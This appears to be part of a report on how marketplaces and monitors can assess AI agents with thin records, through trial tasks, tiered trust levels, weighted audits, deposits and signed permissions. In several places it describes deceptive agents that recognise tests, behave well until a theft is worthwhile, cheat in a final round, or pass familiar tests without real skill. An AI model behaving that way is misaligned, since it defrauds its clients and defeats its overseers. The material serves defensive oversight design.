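Biased priors can make agents behave worse. Şensoy, Cohen and colleagues (2014) analysed repeated games in which each player can cooperate or defect, and found that one player's stereotypes can give others a reason to defect. For example, if a monitor will distrust an agent whatever it does, the agent gains less by behaving well. A monitor that uses group priors should therefore let an agent's own record replace them quickly.

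### Trial tasks

With trial tasks, a monitor can gather evidence about the agent itself without waiting for clients to hire it. The specialist's four clean jobs put an upper limit of 53% on its failure rate. If it also passed 26 realistic trial audits, the limit would drop to about 10%. An AI agent could finish those trials in days, while 26 ordinary jobs would take it 13 years.

Several designs tie trials to permissions. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) sets four levels of trust for each skill:

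- **Shadow:** the agent drafts actions but never carries them out.
- **Assist:** a person approves each action first.
- **Autonomous-sampled:** the agent acts alone, and a person checks a sample.
- **Full:** the agent acts freely, and people review its work afterwards.

A sales agent might have full trust for assessing customers but only shadow trust for negotiating contracts. Some sensitive actions, such as large refunds, remain restricted even if the agent has earned trust elsewhere. The shadow level especially suits agents with thin records, because a client can compare the agents' drafts with what a person did without taking any risk.

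*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) similarly starts each agent with a period in which it can only observe. Later promotions require evidence of competence and a person's approval, but demotion is automatic if quality drops. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and higher pass marks for agents with more autonomy.

*Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, also repeats its tests and automatically demotes an agent if its results get worse, for example after a change of model. This would help with the specialist, whose developer may replace its model between jobs. The monitor could rerun the trials on the new version instead of relying on an older version's jobs.

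Somebody has to write the trials, run them and check the answers. A client that pays for this produces evidence that other clients can use for free, as hiring the freelancers did in Pallais's experiment. Each client therefore has less reason to pay. A marketplace could solve that problem by running the trials itself and publishing the results.

Trials should mainly help a monitor avoid flagging capable agents by mistake and catch incompetent ones. They are much less effective against deceptive agents, which may recognise a test or behave well until they get a job worth stealing from. Chishti and colleagues also warn that agents can learn to pass familiar tests without being good at the work, and suggest generating new tasks each time.

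Asking an agent about its intentions doesn't make up for a thin record. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) includes interview questions for language-model sellers in a simulated online market. One is whether the seller would exploit buyers who can't see its history by selling them poor goods, or build a good first impression. Another is whether it would cheat in the final round, just before the market deletes its reputation. Such questions may reveal careless or openly selfish agents, but a deceptive agent can give the same answers as an honest one.

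### Audits and stronger checks

Random audits of real jobs give an agent fewer clues that somebody is checking. The monitor should audit more often when an agent could steal more, according to the inspection formula. If the specialist's four jobs required a 90% audit rate, the monitor would inspect 3.6 of them on average.

Weighting audits by possible harm can reduce both kinds of error, because it catches more thieves and adds evidence to honest specialists' records, although the inspections use the monitor's resources.

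A monitor can also record how strong each check was, as the AgentReputation framework from Chishti and colleagues does. Scanning code without running it is weakest, automated tests are stronger, and a review by experts who actively look for flaws is strongest. The framework keeps a separate record for each type of work and gives more weight to recent, stronger checks.

If the evidence about an agent is weak for the job, the system can reject the agent, demand a larger deposit or require stricter checks. In the $10 million audit example, the system would reject the busy debugging agent or demand a large deposit from it, while the newer agent with expert-checked audits would pay only the standard deposit. The busy agent could still build a security record by doing smaller audits under expert review.

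Keeping a separate record for each type of work helps specialists, but it also makes each record thinner. An agent with 500 jobs spread evenly over 50 types of work has only ten jobs in each record. Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the framework, and they list the cold-start problem as an open question.

Some honest agents can't show their work because it contains clients' secrets. *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, from CCTI, a research centre announced in November 2026, describes how an agent could use cryptography to prove a specific claim without revealing the data behind it. For example, a supplier's agent might prove that a product meets a specification while keeping the production records private. CCTI's hypothesis is that such proofs will help agents that don't know each other reach agreements. Even if they do, a proof covers only the claim itself, and a proof about past work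 doesn't guarantee honest work in future.

### Deposits

A deposit gives a newcomer something to lose. In the earlier inspection example, a $90 deposit would cut the inspection rate needed for a newcomer's small job from 91% to about 10%.

*Tempting the Agent* explains why a fixed deposit may not be enough. As an agent's reputation improves, clients trust it with more money, so both its future income and the amount it could steal increase. The paper's model therefore ties the deposit to the value of the work. The paper also finds that a larger deposit discourages theft but makes honest work more expensive.

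That expense can be highest per job for agents that rarely work. Suppose it costs an operator 10% a year to tie up money, so a $90 deposit costs $9 a year. That is under 4 cents a job for an agent with 250 jobs a year, but $4.50 a job for the specialist, which has two. If the marketplace held the deposit for only 30 days per job, the specialist would pay about 74 cents a job, but clients would have less time to discover hidden harm.

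Deposits can reduce false flags, since a marketplace can admit agents it would otherwise reject. They also deter deceivers, but only if somebody can prove the harm and take the money. If the marketplace takes deposits for poor work as well as theft, honest agents will sometimes lose theirs through ordinary mistakes. A dishonest client could also make a false complaint, so the marketplace needs a fair way to settle disputes.

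### Signed identity and permission

A digital signature shows that a message came from whoever controls a particular secret key. If the monitor can link the key to a company, it can identify who is responsible for the agent. But the signature doesn't show how the agent will behave, because the same key can sign honest or harmful requests, the agent's model may be unreliable, or an attacker may have hijacked the agent. Xiong and colleagues make the same point about website certificates, which confirm a site's address but not its owner's conduct.

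Identity can still make other evidence more useful. If an operator can't easily get a new identity, whitewashing becomes harder and a bad record does more damage. A monitor can also combine what it knows about all of an operator's agents, but it shouldn't merge their records completely. Ramji and colleagues note that when several agents share a wallet, their payment histories become mixed, and they suggest giving each agent its own key.

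A signed permission is more specific, because it states what a user has allowed an agent to do. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses, recommends three checks before any important action:

1. Check the signature of the company that runs the agent.
2. Check that the user's permission covers this exact action and is still valid.
3. Apply the service's own limits, such as a spending cap, and ask the user to confirm anything unusual or irreversible.

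The service then sends the user a receipt, so the user can see and challenge what the agent did. An honest new agent with permission to spend $50 could use such a service on its first day, because none of the checks depends on its history. A hijacked agent could still misuse that $50, but would have trouble spending more. The service pays to build the checks, and users have to answer more requests for confirmation.

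The limits matter most for agents that a monitor can't recognise. Loosemore points out that an agent working through a customer's own browser can look exactly like the customer. A service that only checked signatures would miss the agent, but a spending cap applies whoever is in control.

Early payment schemes combine signed instructions with restricted means of payment, but Loosemore doesn't know whether this approach will work for services such as health and housing. Common rules are also at an early stage. Constantin (2026) reports in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that the United Nations' digital agency set up a group of experts in July 2026 to develop ways of identifying AI agents and keeping them accountable.

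### Which remedy suits which cause

The best remedy depends on why the record is thin. If the reason isn't known, using an "unknown" label and limiting the stakes are reasonable first steps, because neither requires guessing whether the agent is honest.

| Cause of the thin record | Remedies that fit | Main weakness | Tests on real AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent is new | Small stakes, deposits, trial tasks, endorsements | A patient thief can pass through all of them | Trial tasks, mainly for ability. AgentValve's test used real payment data but no working agents |
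| Clients rarely need it | Trial tasks, audits weighted by harm, separate records for each type of work, short deposits | Limits that grow with each job grow slowly | Trial tasks, mainly for ability. AgentReputation is untested |
| Its developer restricted what it can do | Audits of its private logs, trial tasks, new checks before it gets wider permissions | Good behaviour in a sandbox may not continue outside it | Trial tasks, mainly for ability |
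| It acts where the monitor can't see | Limits on the action itself, signed permissions, the operator's logs | The agent may not identify itself, and the operator may not share its logs | Some agents already sign their requests, but this doesn't test whether monitors make fewer errors |
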